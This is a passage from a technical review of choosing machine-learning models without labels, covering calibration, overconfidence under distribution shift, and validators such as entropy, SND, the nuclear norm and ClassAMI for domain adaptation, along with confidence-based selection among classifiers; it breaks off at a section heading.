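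If the increase on ImageNet16-120 is all overconfidence, a search that selects for confidence gives the widest networks a five-point advantage unrelated to accuracy. This does little harm while wider networks are also more accurate, but once extra width stops improving accuracy, the search would keep choosing wider networks.

### Calibration on different data sets

A designer could try to correct for overconfidence by measuring each architecture's calibration gap on an old labelled data set and subtracting it from the architecture's confidence on a new one. This works only if each architecture's gap is similar on both data sets, or at least if ranking the architectures by gap gives the same order on both.

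Tao and colleagues found that the ranking of networks by ECE on CIFAR-10 had little relation to their ranking on CIFAR-100 and none to their ranking on ImageNet16-120. Among the 1,000 most accurate networks, the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet16-120 rankings were negatively correlated. The rankings on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet16-120, which both have at least 100 classes, agreed more closely. For eleven vision transformers, the ImageNet16-120 ranking also agreed poorly with the rankings on the two CIFAR datasets.

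These comparisons use separately trained copies of each architecture, so they show that calibration is not a stable property of an architecture. They don't test how a single trained model's calibration changes on new data.

### Temperature scaling and the ranking

Networks' calibration rankings before and after temperature scaling were almost unrelated. On CIFAR-10 with 15 bins, the τ between the two rankings was 0.05, meaning they ordered about 53% of pairs the same way. For six hand-designed networks trained on CIFAR-100 with various loss functions, Tao and colleagues found a negative correlation between calibration before and after scaling.

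This suggests that most of the variation in raw ECE comes from the scale of the logits. Choosing candidates for low raw ECE is therefore largely wasted effort if the system later applies temperature scaling.

The ranking after scaling is unreliable. Rankings based on 15 and 500 bins had a τ of 0.70 before scaling but only 0.09 after. When little real miscalibration is left, random variation in bins with few predictions probably accounts for much of the measured ECE. Consistent with this, increasing the number of bins to 500 raised the ECE of scaled networks about fivefold.

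### Confidence under distribution shift

For a search without labels, the more important case is a trained model given inputs that differ from its training data. In the classic study, a 2019 comparison by Ovadia and colleagues, accuracy and calibration both fell as the inputs became more distorted. Ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks, held up best. The study also showed the limits of temperature scaling.

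Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, repeated this kind of test on satellite and aerial images. They compared 16 encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers, and trained a linear classifier on top of each. Eight encoders had learned from satellite or aerial images and seven from ordinary photographs. The last, a baseline, used random, untrained filters. The researchers then added artificial clouds, sensor noise or motion blur to the images at five strengths.

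On clean images, the satellite and general-purpose encoders had almost equal accuracy (0.847 and 0.839) and ECE (0.034 and 0.038). Under distortion, nearly every model became overconfident. The table gives averages over the 16 encoders and four classification data sets, with ECE averaged from the paper's figures for each encoder. The last column equals mean confidence if all the calibration error is overconfidence, and is otherwise an upper limit on mean confidence.

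| Images | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy + ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.88 |
| Motion blur, strength 3 | 0.66 | 0.13 | 0.79 |
| Cloud, strength 3 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Cloud, strength 5 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Sensor noise, strength 3 | 0.15 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Sensor noise, strength 5 | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.75 |

Accuracy fell by 69 points from clean images to the heaviest cloud, while confidence fell by only about 23. Accuracy halved between the two noise levels, but confidence stayed about the same.

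A search depends on differences between candidates, and confidence is a worse guide to these than the averages suggest. At cloud strength 3, the satellite encoders had a mean ECE of 0.40, against 0.24 for the general-purpose ones. Across all the distortions, the satellite encoders were slightly less accurate on average. A search by confidence on cloudy images would therefore tend to pick satellite encoders, which would be roughly 15 points more confident but no more accurate. The random-filter baseline, a more extreme case, was the least accurate model on clean images. Its ECE of 0.92 under strength-3 noise means that its confidence was above about 0.9 and its accuracy below about 0.1. The average confidence of the 16 models was about 0.74, so a ranking by confidence would have put this baseline near the top.

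Lehmann and colleagues suggest that the groups differ because the satellite encoders' features changed less when the images deteriorated. The classifier therefore received similar inputs and remained confident even though the information it needed was gone. One encoder, Panopticon, was an exception, with stable features but little overconfidence. The two groups also differ in architecture and training recipe, so the study can't attribute the gap to satellite images alone.

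Choosing a well-calibrated encoder in advance would not have solved the problem, because the ECE rankings on clean images and at cloud strength 3 barely agreed (τ = 0.07, compared with 0.39 for accuracy). These values are imprecise because there were only 16 encoders, but agreement with the clean-image ranking weakened as strength increased under all three distortions. The ECE rankings at cloud strengths 3 and 5 agreed much better (τ = 0.72), so a few labelled images with moderate cloud might be more useful than many clear ones.

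Temperature scaling fitted on clean images barely changed the satellite encoders' ECE at cloud strength 3 (0.400 before, 0.403 after). Ensembles helped somewhat. A Gaussian-process classifier, which gives a range of possible predictions instead of a single one, roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud but tripled ECE on clean images.

The amount of training data also matters, because searches often train candidates on a small sample to save computation. When Lehmann and colleagues compared classifiers trained on 1% and on 75% of the data, the two accuracy rankings correlated with a τ of 0.75, and the two ECE rankings with a τ of 0.28. A candidate's calibration gap after training on a small sample is therefore a poor predictor of its gap after full training.

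### Setting aside uncertain predictions

Even an overconfident model may be less confident when it is wrong than when it is right. A selective classifier uses this difference by answering only when its confidence exceeds a threshold and leaving the other cases to a person or another system. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares such classifiers with an ideal one that sets aside all its wrong answers before any right one. If a model has accuracy a and answers a share c of the cases, the ideal accuracy on those cases is 1 when c is at most a, and a/c otherwise. For a model that is 84% accurate, setting aside 10% of cases, all of them wrong, could raise accuracy on the rest to 0.84/0.90 = 93.3%, while setting aside a random 10% would leave it at 84% on average.

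They trace the shortfall from this ideal to ambiguous inputs, limited model capacity, a poor ordering of the inputs by confidence, small samples, and a remainder that includes distribution shift. Calibration methods that only stretch or compress the confidence scale do little to change the ordering. Temperature scaling cannot change it when there are two classes, though it occasionally does when there are more. For example, the logits (1, 0, −10) give a lower confidence than (1.8, 0, 0) at a temperature of 1 (0.73 versus 0.75), but a higher one at a temperature of 2 (0.62 versus 0.55).

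Rescaling a two-class model's logits can change where the model ranks in a confidence-based search, but it doesn't change how the model's own predictions are ordered by confidence. Selective classification relies on that order, so it avoids this problem. If distribution shift destroys the order, however, rescaling can't restore it.

The satellite study found that confidence ranked predictions much less reliably as distortion increased. On average, the gain in accuracy from setting aside the least confident 10% of cases fell towards zero. It dropped slightly below zero for the random-filter baseline under cloud and for three satellite encoders under sensor noise, meaning that the predictions these models discarded were right more often than the ones they kept.

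Part of this decline follows arithmetically from lower accuracy. With a perfect ordering, dropping 10% of cases gains only 1.7 points at an accuracy of 0.15, compared with 9.3 points at 0.84. The excess area under the risk-coverage curve (eAURC) is a fairer measure. It averages the shortfall from the ideal over all values of c. A perfect ordering scores 0, and a random one scores −a ln a. The table compares Lehmann and colleagues' average eAURC with the random value at the average accuracy.

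| Images | Accuracy | eAURC | eAURC of a random order | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.84 | 0.038 | 0.146 | 26% |
| Motion blur, strength 5 | 0.47 | 0.148 | 0.355 | 42% |
| Cloud, strength 3 | 0.34 | 0.187 | 0.367 | 51% |
| Cloud, strength 5 | 0.15 | 0.201 | 0.285 | 71% |

The ratios are approximate because they come from averages over models and data sets. They suggest that confidence still carried some information about which predictions were right at cloud strength 3, but much less than on clean images. All the distortions in the study were synthetic, and the strongest left almost no usable image, so milder real-world changes may do less damage.

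### Correlations before any selection

None of these researchers used confidence to choose a model. They measured correlations across candidates that had not been selected for confidence, so the correlations are a poor basis for predicting which candidate a search that favours confidence would return.

Suppose confidence ranks 1,000 ordinary networks well, and someone adds one collapsed network that always predicts the wrong class with full confidence. The collapsed network is in 1,000 of the 500,500 pairs, or 0.2%, so it lowers τ by about 0.004 at most. That change would be hard to notice in a survey, but a search for the highest confidence would return the collapsed network.

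The NATS-Bench networks also vary less than the candidates in many searches. Within each part of the collection, all networks trained for the same number of passes through the data. A search that also varies training length or the loss function can change the size of the logits more directly, so its calibration gaps could easily vary more than those Tao and colleagues measured.

A direct test could rank the networks in their collection by mean confidence and check the accuracy of those at the top. However, the 102 measurements do not include mean confidence, and the closest published tests rank checkpoints adapted to new data.

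## Choosing checkpoints and settings without labels

Researchers in unsupervised domain adaptation regularly have to choose among models without labels, and several groups have tested whether confidence can make the choice. In this field, a model learns from labelled images of one kind, called the source, and must then classify unlabelled images of another kind, called the target. The source might be product photographs from a shopping website, and the target webcam pictures of the same kinds of object. Most adaptation methods train on both collections at once and minimise a sum of two losses:

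L = L_source + λ × L_adapt

L_source penalises mistakes on the labelled source images. L_adapt uses the unlabelled target images, and each method defines it differently. In DANN, for example, a second network is trained to predict from the model's internal features which collection an image came from, and L_adapt penalises the model when that prediction is correct. λ sets the balance between the two losses.

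The choice of hyperparameters, which include λ, the learning rate and the length of training, can decide whether adaptation works at all. *Rethinking Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Semantic Segmentation* (Wang, Suganuma and Okatani, 2022) reports results for models adapted from video-game street scenes to real ones. The models label every pixel and are scored on the average overlap between predicted and true regions, out of 100. For a method called AdvEnt, changing two settings moved the score between 6.9 and 43.7. For another, CBST, it stayed between 45.3 and 46.9.

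Most published work chooses checkpoints using the target labels, which a real user of these methods would not have. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2022), in *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, call this approach the oracle.

### The entropy criterion

Morerio and colleagues proposed choosing the checkpoint whose predictions on target images have the lowest average entropy. This criterion needs no source data and has no settings of its own.

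Morerio and colleagues applied entropy-based selection only to their own adaptation method. Saito, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Tune it the Right Way*, tried it on several others. For each method they varied one hyperparameter over four or five values, saved checkpoints during 10,000 training steps, and recorded the accuracy of the checkpoint with the lowest entropy. The table shows their results on Office-Home, a set of images of everyday objects in 65 classes, when the target contained only some of the source's classes. Each figure is an average over three source-target pairs.

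| Adaptation method | Worst checkpoint | Lowest-entropy checkpoint | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC (groups similar target images) | 49.9% | 72.0% | 72.5% |
| Pseudo-labelling (trains on the model's own confident answers) | 50.0% | 59.6% | 67.5% |
| CDAN (aligns source and target features) | 51.9% | 56.6% | 61.4% |
| MCC (penalises confusion between classes) | 51.0% | 52.1% | 67.9% |

Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest entropy gave almost the best result for NC and almost the worst for MCC. MCC's training loss discourages predictions that are split between classes, so even its badly tuned checkpoints are probably confident. When source and target had the same classes, though, the lowest-entropy MCC checkpoint averaged 75.2%, close to the 77.8% for the best possible choice.

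Entropy cannot detect a model that has collapsed to one class, which is the failure Musgrave and colleagues give as their example, or one that confidently sorts the images into several groups that do not match the true classes. Saito and colleagues produced the second kind of failure with artificial data. Their source had two classes of points, centred on (0, 0) and (5, 5), and their target was a shifted version of just one class. Because DANN is trained to make the target resemble the source, it confidently assigned many of the target points to the absent class. Average entropy was very low, so the criterion ranked this model above one with no adaptation, which classified the points better.

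The same thing happened with real images. When Saito and colleagues used DANN on Office-Home with classes missing from the target domain, the checkpoint chosen by entropy was 35.1% accurate, while the one chosen by their own criterion, explained below, was 70.8% accurate. Wang and colleagues write that such confident mistakes often occur in practice.

### A million checkpoints

Musgrave and colleagues tested label-free selection on a much larger scale. They trained ten adaptation methods on 31 source-target pairs, using two feature layers for 19 of the pairs and one for the other 12. For each combination of method, pair and layer, they drew 100 random hyperparameter settings and saved 20 checkpoints per run, which gave 1,000,000 checkpoints in total. They then ranked the checkpoints with 35 versions of eight scores and compared each ranking with true target accuracy.

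The Spearman correlation, the usual way to compare two rankings, counts every checkpoint equally. A search keeps only the top checkpoint, so Musgrave and colleagues give more weight to checkpoints near the top of either ranking. They express each checkpoint's score rank and accuracy rank as fractions of the highest rank, then square the larger fraction to get the weight. A checkpoint at the top of either ranking has a weight of 1, and one halfway up both has a weight of 0.25. They report correlations on a scale from −100 to 100.

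Results from adapting a classifier from photographs to artworks in Office-Home show why the weights matter. Entropy had a high ordinary correlation with accuracy, 84.5, but a weighted correlation of only 24.7. Low-accuracy checkpoints mostly had high entropy, so entropy could separate bad models from reasonable ones. But near the top of the ranking, checkpoints with accuracies from 40% to 70% had almost the same entropy, so choosing among them by entropy was close to random.

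The value of 24.7 matches the results tables' entry for entropy on the source training images. Entropy on the target images, the version Morerio and colleagues proposed, had a weighted correlation of 36.8, compared with 92.3 for accuracy on held-out source images on the same task.

Even the weighted correlation can be high when the selected checkpoint is very inaccurate, just as one collapsed network among 1,000 barely changes Kendall's τ. If a score ranks 100 checkpoints perfectly except that it puts the least accurate one first, the weighted correlation is still about 84. The accuracy of the selected model, which Saito and colleagues reported, is therefore a useful second measure, although it depends more on chance.

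### Where entropy ranked

The table gives the average weighted correlation for the best version of each score. Office31 and Office-Home are smaller collections of object images, and DomainNet126 is a larger one with clip art, paintings, photographs and sketches.

| Score | Office31 and Office-Home | DomainNet126 |
|---|---|---|
| Source accuracy | 86.7 | 76.3 |
| DEVN (source loss, weighted towards target-like images) | 81.2 | 61.0 |
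| ClassAMI (agreement between predictions and clusters) | 75.9 | 80.6 |
| Nuclear norm | 60.6 | 84.5 |
| Entropy, best version | 47.0 | 77.2 |
| Entropy, target images only | 44.4 | 64.8 |
| DEV (DEVN without its correction) | 30.1 | 65.9 |
| ClassSS (separation of clusters) | 13.6 | 37.9 |
| Soft neighbourhood density | −74.6 | −73.1 |

Entropy came fifth of eight on the Office collections and third on DomainNet126. The third place depends on measuring entropy on the source training images, which have labels for the model to learn from. When measured on target images only, entropy came fifth on both. Low entropy on the source images probably indicates that training has not damaged what the model knew.

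Choosing the best version of a score after seeing the results also gives that score an advantage it would not have when no labels are available. This matters most for ClassAMI, whose correlation on the Office collections was 75.9 when Musgrave and colleagues computed it on source and target features together, but −21.3 on target features alone.

On average over the Office collections and DomainNet126, source accuracy was the best score for six of the ten adaptation methods, ClassAMI for three, the nuclear norm for one and entropy for none.

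### Source accuracy and its relatives

Source accuracy is the simplest alternative to confidence. It is the share of labelled source images that the model classifies correctly, ideally measured on held-out images. Rescaling the logits cannot change it, and a model that predicts the same class for every image scores badly. It works as long as models that are more accurate on the source are also more accurate on the target.

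On DomainNet126, ranking by source accuracy put most checkpoints in the right order but placed the unadapted model first. For DANN adapting from clip art to photographs, the five runs ranked highest by source accuracy averaged 44.1% on the target, the same as the unadapted model, while the oracle's choices averaged 53.8%. Adaptation often lowers source accuracy slightly while improving results on the target, so a search by source accuracy can reject every model that improves on the unadapted one.

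Deep embedded validation (DEV) tries to make the source images more representative. It trains a second classifier to tell source images from target ones and then averages the model's loss on held-out source images, with larger weights for images that look like target images. DEV also includes a correction term meant to reduce random variation:

η = Cov(weighted loss, weight) / Var(weight)

If the weights hardly vary, the denominator is close to zero and the DEV score can become very large. DEVN, which Musgrave and colleagues introduced, limits this by dividing the weights by their maximum. That change raised the correlation on the Office collections from 30.1 to 81.2, but DEVN did slightly worse than DEV on DomainNet126. Both scores require source images, which a user who has downloaded only a trained model does not have.

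ClassAMI clusters the images by their internal features, using k-means, and measures how well the clusters agree with the predicted classes. The measure is adjusted mutual information, which corrects for agreement by chance. Only the predicted class enters the calculation, so greater confidence alone does not raise a checkpoint's score. ClassAMI was the only score in the top three on both groups of data.

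### The nuclear norm

The nuclear norm is higher when predictions are confident and when they are spread over many classes. The predictions form a table P with one row per image and one column per class. The singular values of P measure how far the rows extend in each of several perpendicular directions, and the nuclear norm is their sum. If all the rows are identical, only one singular value is above zero.

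Four images and two classes are enough to see the effect:

| Predictions for the four images | Mean entropy | Singular values | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) for every image | 0.69 | 1.41 and 0 | 1.41 |
| (1, 0) for every image | 0 | 2 and 0 | 2.00 |
| (1, 0) for three, (0, 1) for one | 0 | 1.73 and 1 | 2.73 |
| (1, 0) for two, (0, 1) for two | 0 | 1.41 and 1.41 | 2.83 |

The last three models have the same entropy. The nuclear norm is much lower for the one that always gives the same answer than for the other two, so it detects the simplest form of collapse.

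The nuclear norm does not measure whether the varied answers are right, since swapping the two classes on every image leaves it unchanged. It is also highest when the model uses the classes equally, whatever their true proportions. If three of the four images show cats and one shows a dog, the perfect model has a nuclear norm of 2.73, while a model that mistakes one cat for a dog scores 2.83. This could be a serious fault in medical screening, where most patients are healthy.

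The results were mixed, as the table of scores shows. The nuclear norm ranked first on DomainNet126 and on the remaining task, which adapts from plain handwritten digits to digits on coloured backgrounds. It ranked fourth on the Office collections, but it beat entropy there and on DomainNet126, which suggests that checking for variety prevents some of entropy's failures.

### Soft neighbourhood density

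Saito and colleagues proposed soft neighbourhood density (SND) as a remedy for confident misalignment. Their idea is that images close together before adaptation probably belong to the same class, so a good model should keep them together. SND takes five steps:

1. Take the model's class probabilities for every target image and scale each list of probabilities to length 1.
2. Compute the similarity between every pair of images as the dot product of their lists, leaving out each image's similarity to itself.
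3. For each image, divide its similarities by 0.05 and apply the softmax, which turns them into weights on the other images that sum to 1.
4. Compute the entropy of these weights.
5. Average the entropies over all images, and choose the checkpoint with the highest average.

High entropy is good here because the distribution is over neighbours instead of classes. Suppose an image has a similarity of 1 to three others and 0 to two more. The three near neighbours each get about a third of the weight, and the entropy is ln 3 ≈ 1.10. If a badly adapted model lowers two of the three similarities to 0.8, the remaining close neighbour gets 96% of the weight, and the entropy falls to 0.18. Splitting a natural group therefore lowers SND, even if the model is fully confident about each part.

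In Saito and colleagues' experiments, checkpoints selected with SND were more accurate on average than those selected with entropy. The figures below are the selected checkpoints' accuracies, averaged over four adaptation methods.

| Checkpoint selected by | Office and Office-Home, same classes | Office-Home, classes missing from target | VisDA and DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source loss | 71.1% | 62.7% | 65.1% |
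| DEV | 71.6% | 60.5% | 64.0% |
| Entropy | 71.9% | 60.1% | 64.9% |
| SND | 74.3% | 66.0% | 65.8% |
| Target labels (best possible) | 75.5% | 67.3% | 67.2% |

SND's advantage was largest when the target was missing some classes, which is where entropy failed badly with MCC. The advantage was about one point on the two larger collections, where tuning mattered less.

SND also fails when a model gives the same output for all N target images. Every similarity is then 1, and every image's weights are equal. The entropy reaches its maximum, ln(N − 1), so a search by SND would choose this fully collapsed model over any other. Saito and colleagues acknowledge this and advise checking that the model still fits the source data, but a model that collapses only on the target data could pass that check.

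They also describe a case that checking on unlabelled data would not resolve. In artificial data, they placed the same number of target points in either six groups or one, and SND was higher with one group (7.49 against 6.79). Whether SND then led to the better model depended on the points' true class. This is an instance of the limit that Garg and colleagues proved for unlabelled data in general.

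### Why SND came first in one study and last in another

Musgrave and colleagues' results for SND are nearly the reverse of Saito and colleagues'. All nine versions of SND had strongly negative correlations with accuracy. The version that Saito and colleagues recommend, which uses class probabilities and a temperature of 0.05, scored −81.3 on the Office collections and −87.0 on DomainNet126. An uninformative measure would score near zero, but here the checkpoints with the highest SND tended to be among the least accurate.

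Differences between the searches could explain much of this. Saito and colleagues tried a few values near each method's default, such as five values of λ between 0.1 and 1.5 for CDAN. Musgrave and colleagues drew learning rates at random from 0.00001 to 0.1 and, for most methods, drew the weight on the source loss from 0 to 1. Some of their models must have trained with a very high learning rate or with almost no influence from the source labels. SND assumes that the model is well trained on the source, and models that aren't can collapse and get top scores.

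If this explanation is right, both results can be correct. SND would help with fine adjustments to a method that already works but would be dangerous in a broad search. Automated searches are usually broad, because their purpose is to explore settings that nobody has checked. Neither paper tests this explanation by running SND on a narrow range and then widening it.

Entropy worsened less in the broad search, where its correlations stayed positive on average. Learning rates that are too large often make a model both uncertain and inaccurate, and entropy then correctly ranks it low.

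### When training already rewards the score

Several adaptation methods train a model to be confident on the target data. If a search then uses confidence to choose among the resulting checkpoints, it selects for the same quantity they were trained to increase. By Goodhart's law, confidence should then be a less informative test.

Musgrave and colleagues' tables allow a rough check. One of their ten methods, BNM, trains the model to increase the nuclear norm of its predictions, which is also one of their eight scores. The table compares BNM with four other methods on DomainNet126, with each score computed on source training images and target images together.

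| Training method | Nuclear norm | Entropy | ClassAMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATDOC (a form of pseudo-labelling) | 97.5 | 80.3 | 92.0 |
| BSP (limits the largest singular values of the features) | 83.8 | 75.1 | 62.3 |
| DANN | 81.1 | 50.3 | 49.2 |
| CDAN | 79.9 | 74.4 | 80.8 |
| BNM (raises the nuclear norm) | 67.9 | 56.5 | 90.4 |

The nuclear norm had its lowest correlation for BNM, the method that trains on it. ClassAMI ranked the BNM checkpoints very well, so they were not simply harder to rank. Entropy, like the nuclear norm, ranked them poorly, as one would expect if training had pushed them all towards high confidence.

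The evidence from the Office collections is weaker. The correlation for the nuclear norm was 91.9 for ATDOC and 43.4 for BNM, which trains on the nuclear norm, but it was similarly low for BSP (41.9), which does not. Training on a score may therefore be only one of several reasons why it stops working. A cautious designer would still choose checkpoints using a score that played no part in their training.

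### Comparing test sets and comparing candidates

Confidence looks better in related research that estimates one trained model's accuracy on many unlabelled data sets, rather than ranking many candidates on one data set. *MANO* (Xie, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) compared a new measure, MaNo, with eleven others, including average confidence, entropy and the nuclear norm. It reports R², the share of the variation in accuracy that a straight line fitted to the scores explains. The figures are averages over three networks.

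| Test data | Average confidence | Entropy | Nuclear norm | MaNo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, artificial distortions | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| TinyImageNet, artificial distortions | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| DomainNet, a different style of image | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| PACS, a different style of image | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.89 |

Average confidence predicted accuracy very well on distorted ImageNet images but poorly on PACS, which mixes photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. For one of the three networks tested on PACS, a 50-layer ResNet, the R² between average confidence and accuracy was 0.07. Xie and colleagues attribute such failures to poor calibration. Softmax exponentiates the logits, so an error in a large logit distorts the probabilities disproportionately.

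Xie and colleagues' remedy has two steps. When the model's predictions are fairly uncertain on average, the first step replaces the exponential in softmax with 1 + z + z²/2, which grows more slowly. For logits of 10, 5 and 0, softmax gives the top class 0.993. The replacement gives values of 61, 18.5 and 1. Subtracting the smallest value from each and dividing by the new total leaves the top class with 0.77. The second step raises every class's share to the fourth power, averages the results over images and classes, and takes the fourth root. A higher score means more confident predictions.

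MaNo would be risky as a search score. Xie and colleagues prove that it depends only on the average of a quantity closely related to entropy, so any model that gives one class a share of 1 on every image gets the maximum score, whether it is perfect or has collapsed. The slower-growing formula does not prevent this, because MaNo switches back to the ordinary softmax when predictions are very confident. The formula also does not always improve simpler measures. With an 18-layer network on PACS, it raised the R² of the nuclear norm from 0.61 to 0.85 but lowered that of average confidence from 0.59 to 0.57.

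A confidence-based estimate that is reliable for one model may not be reliable for choosing among many. A fixed model has the same weights on every data set, so a fall in its confidence usually means the new images are harder for it. Two candidates, however, can differ in confidence just because one has larger logits. The high correlations on ImageNet are therefore stronger evidence for using confidence to monitor a deployed model than for using it to choose which model to deploy.

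### The cost of choosing without labels

Musgrave and colleagues also measured how much accuracy users lose by having no target labels. For each adaptation method, they took the score with the highest average correlation, selected the five runs it ranked highest, and compared their accuracy with that of the oracle's top five. The average loss ranged from 1.7 to 6.3 percentage points, depending on the method.

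That loss can cancel the benefit of adaptation. On the digits task, the unadapted model was 57.6% accurate. The runs that ClassAMI selected for BNM averaged 24.8%, although the oracle's selection reached 63.3%. Musgrave and colleagues treat this task as an outlier, but a user without target labels could not have known that. They conclude that leaving the original model alone is sometimes better.

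A few labels can remove much of this risk. Wang and colleagues argue that anyone who plans to use a model needs some labelled target images anyway to check that it works. They set aside 400 labelled street scenes for testing and used between 1 and 100 others to choose hyperparameters, repeating this over 30 random splits. A few labelled images were enough to tune some of the six adaptation methods, but other methods needed many more. Each street scene contains many labelled pixels, so a classifier that gives one answer per image would probably need more labelled images.

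The same images can also be used for training. Wang and colleagues continued training the original model on several dozen labelled street scenes, with no unlabelled ones, and it outperformed many of the adaptation methods.

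## Choosing among finished models and prompts by their confidence

A label-free checkpoint search selects one model for the whole data set. A system can instead keep several finished models, run all of them on each input, and use the most confident model's answer. This can do better than any one of them alone if the models are good at different things. But it compares confidence directly across models, so a model that is overconfident everywhere can be chosen for every input.

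### An example with two models

Suppose models A and B each sort 100 daytime and 100 nighttime photographs into two classes. Within each group of 100, a model has the same confidence on every photograph. A is perfectly calibrated, while B's logits are three times too large.

| Photographs | Model | Correct | Raw confidence | Confidence after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | A | 90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
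| Day | B | 70 | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| Night | A | 70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Night | B | 80 | 0.98 | 0.80 |

B has the higher raw confidence on every photograph, so the system always uses B and gets 150 of the 200 right (75%). A alone would get 160 right (80%). The loss comes from the day photographs, where B makes 30 mistakes and A would make 10. Temperature scaling gives T = 3 for B and leaves A unchanged. The rule then uses A for the day photographs and B for the night photographs, and gets 170 right (85%), more than either model alone.

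One temperature is enough here because B's logits are too large by the same factor on every photograph. A single temperature can't correct overconfidence that varies between groups of inputs. Suppose a model is right on 97% of common inputs and 76% of rare ones, but its logits are equally large on both. Any temperature will then give both groups the same confidence. If rare inputs make up 5% of the labelled set, the best-fitting temperature sets that confidence to 0.96. A second, well-calibrated model that is right on 87% of the rare inputs would have a confidence of 0.87 on them, so choosing by confidence would pick the less accurate first model on every rare input.

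### Averaging confidence within clusters

Standard training often produces a classifier that relies on a shortcut, such as recognising waterbirds by the water behind them. Other training methods discourage shortcuts, usually at some cost in accuracy on typical images. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Based Model Selection*, propose keeping both kinds of classifier and choosing between them by confidence. They give these accuracies for Waterbirds, a set of bird images in which the background usually matches the type of bird:

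| Images | Standard training | Robust training (JTT) |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 96.7% | 93.0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 99.2% | 95.4% |
| Landbirds on water | 76.1% | 86.8% |
| Waterbirds on land | 76.8% | 87.6% |

Their method is meant for subpopulation shift, in which the test data contain the same groups as the training data but in different proportions. It takes four steps and needs no labels from the test data:

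1. Fit a temperature to each classifier on held-out labelled data from the original source.
2. Use k-means to divide the test inputs into clusters of similar inputs, with about 50 in each.
3. Average each classifier's confidence over each cluster.
4. For every input in a cluster, use the classifier with the highest average.

The table compares this with simpler methods. Each figure is an average over test sets with different mixtures of common and rare groups. Besides Waterbirds, the data sets are CelebA (whether a person's hair is blond), MultiNLI (whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither) and MetaShift (cats and dogs in settings absent from training).

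| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single classifier | 90.71% | 89.88% | 81.36% | 82.41% |
| Average of the classifiers' logits | 90.36% | 87.15% | 81.98% | 82.56% |
| Most confident classifier for each input | 90.36% | 88.07% | 81.93% | 82.56% |
| Most confident classifier for each cluster | 91.72% | 90.96% | 81.62% | 83.78% |

Choosing a classifier for each cluster gave the best result on all three image collections, beating even a single classifier picked with hindsight. On MultiNLI it did slightly worse than choosing one for each input, because the clusters did not match the groups of sentences.

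Choosing a classifier separately for each input worked much less well, and did worse than the best single classifier on Waterbirds and CelebA. With two classifiers and two classes, it gives the same answer as averaging their logits on a common scale. If one classifier's logit is 2 higher for "cat" than for "dog", and the other's is 1 higher for "dog", the average favours "cat", which is also the more confident classifier's answer. The two methods have identical accuracy on MetaShift, which has two classes and two base classifiers.

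Averaging confidence over a cluster helps because confidence on a single input is noisy. Even clusters of five raised accuracy on Waterbirds to 91.55%, and sizes from 10 to 500 gave between 91.6% and 92.0%. But averaging does not remove overconfidence that affects a whole cluster.

The method therefore depends on calibration. Chen and colleagues find the lowest ECE that each classifier can reach, take the highest of these values as the target, and set every other classifier's temperature so that its ECE is as close as possible to the target. The aim is to make the classifiers equally miscalibrated. But ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so a classifier can usually reach the target with either, and the procedure has no rule for choosing between them. Chen and colleagues did not test the method without calibration, so their results do not show how much this step contributes.

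The source data used for calibration also come mostly from common groups. The method succeeded on the rare groups, which suggests that the shortcut classifiers were less confident on them, unlike the model with equal logits in the example above. This might not be true on another data set.

Chen and colleagues also used the method to choose hyperparameters. From six JTT models with different learning rates and weight decay, they took the one that the method selected for the most inputs. It had the highest or nearly the highest accuracy on each group. They believed theirs was the first method to tune hyperparameters without target labels, but Saito and colleagues had done so in 2021.

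### Two selectors for optimisation software

Confidence has also worked as a guide outside image and text classification. Tuning a machine-learning model's settings is an optimisation problem, and the fastest optimisation program varies from one problem to the next. In *Hybridizing Target- and SHAP-encoded Features for Algorithm Selection in Mixed-variable Black-box Optimization*, Dietrich, Prager and colleagues (2024) trained two classifiers to predict which of four programs would be fastest on each of 702 tuning problems.

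Both selectors are random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. They differ in how they turn non-numerical settings into numbers. One replaces each option with the average result for that option (target encoding). The other uses SHAP values, which estimate how much the option contributed to each result. The two selectors did about equally well overall but often failed on different problems.

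Dietrich and colleagues tried two ways of combining the two selectors. In the first, they used the prediction of whichever selector gave its top choice the higher probability. In the second, they trained a third model, the meta-model, to predict which selector would do better. The table shows the running time of the chosen program divided by that of the fastest, averaged over all problems, so 1 is perfect.

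| Method | Average ratio |
|---|---|
| The same program for every problem | 169.19 |
| SHAP selector | 18.16 |
| Target-encoding selector | 17.88 |
| Selector chosen by the meta-model | 16.18 |
| More confident selector | 14.68 |
| Better selector every time, chosen with hindsight | 10.82 |

The improvement was measured by dividing each ratio by the ratio that the better selector would have achieved on the same problem. On that scale, trusting the more confident selector closed 43.10% of the gap between the target-encoding selector and perfect switching, compared with 25.84% for the meta-model.

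Despite the overall gain, the confidence rule did worse than the target-encoding selector alone in three of the eight groups of problems. For problems that involved tuning decision trees, for instance, the average ratio rose from 1.66 to 2.20. Averages of ratios depend heavily on a few very slow choices, so much of the overall gain may come from avoiding some of them. Dietrich and colleagues could not explain why the two selectors fail on different problems.

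### Why confidence works in these cases

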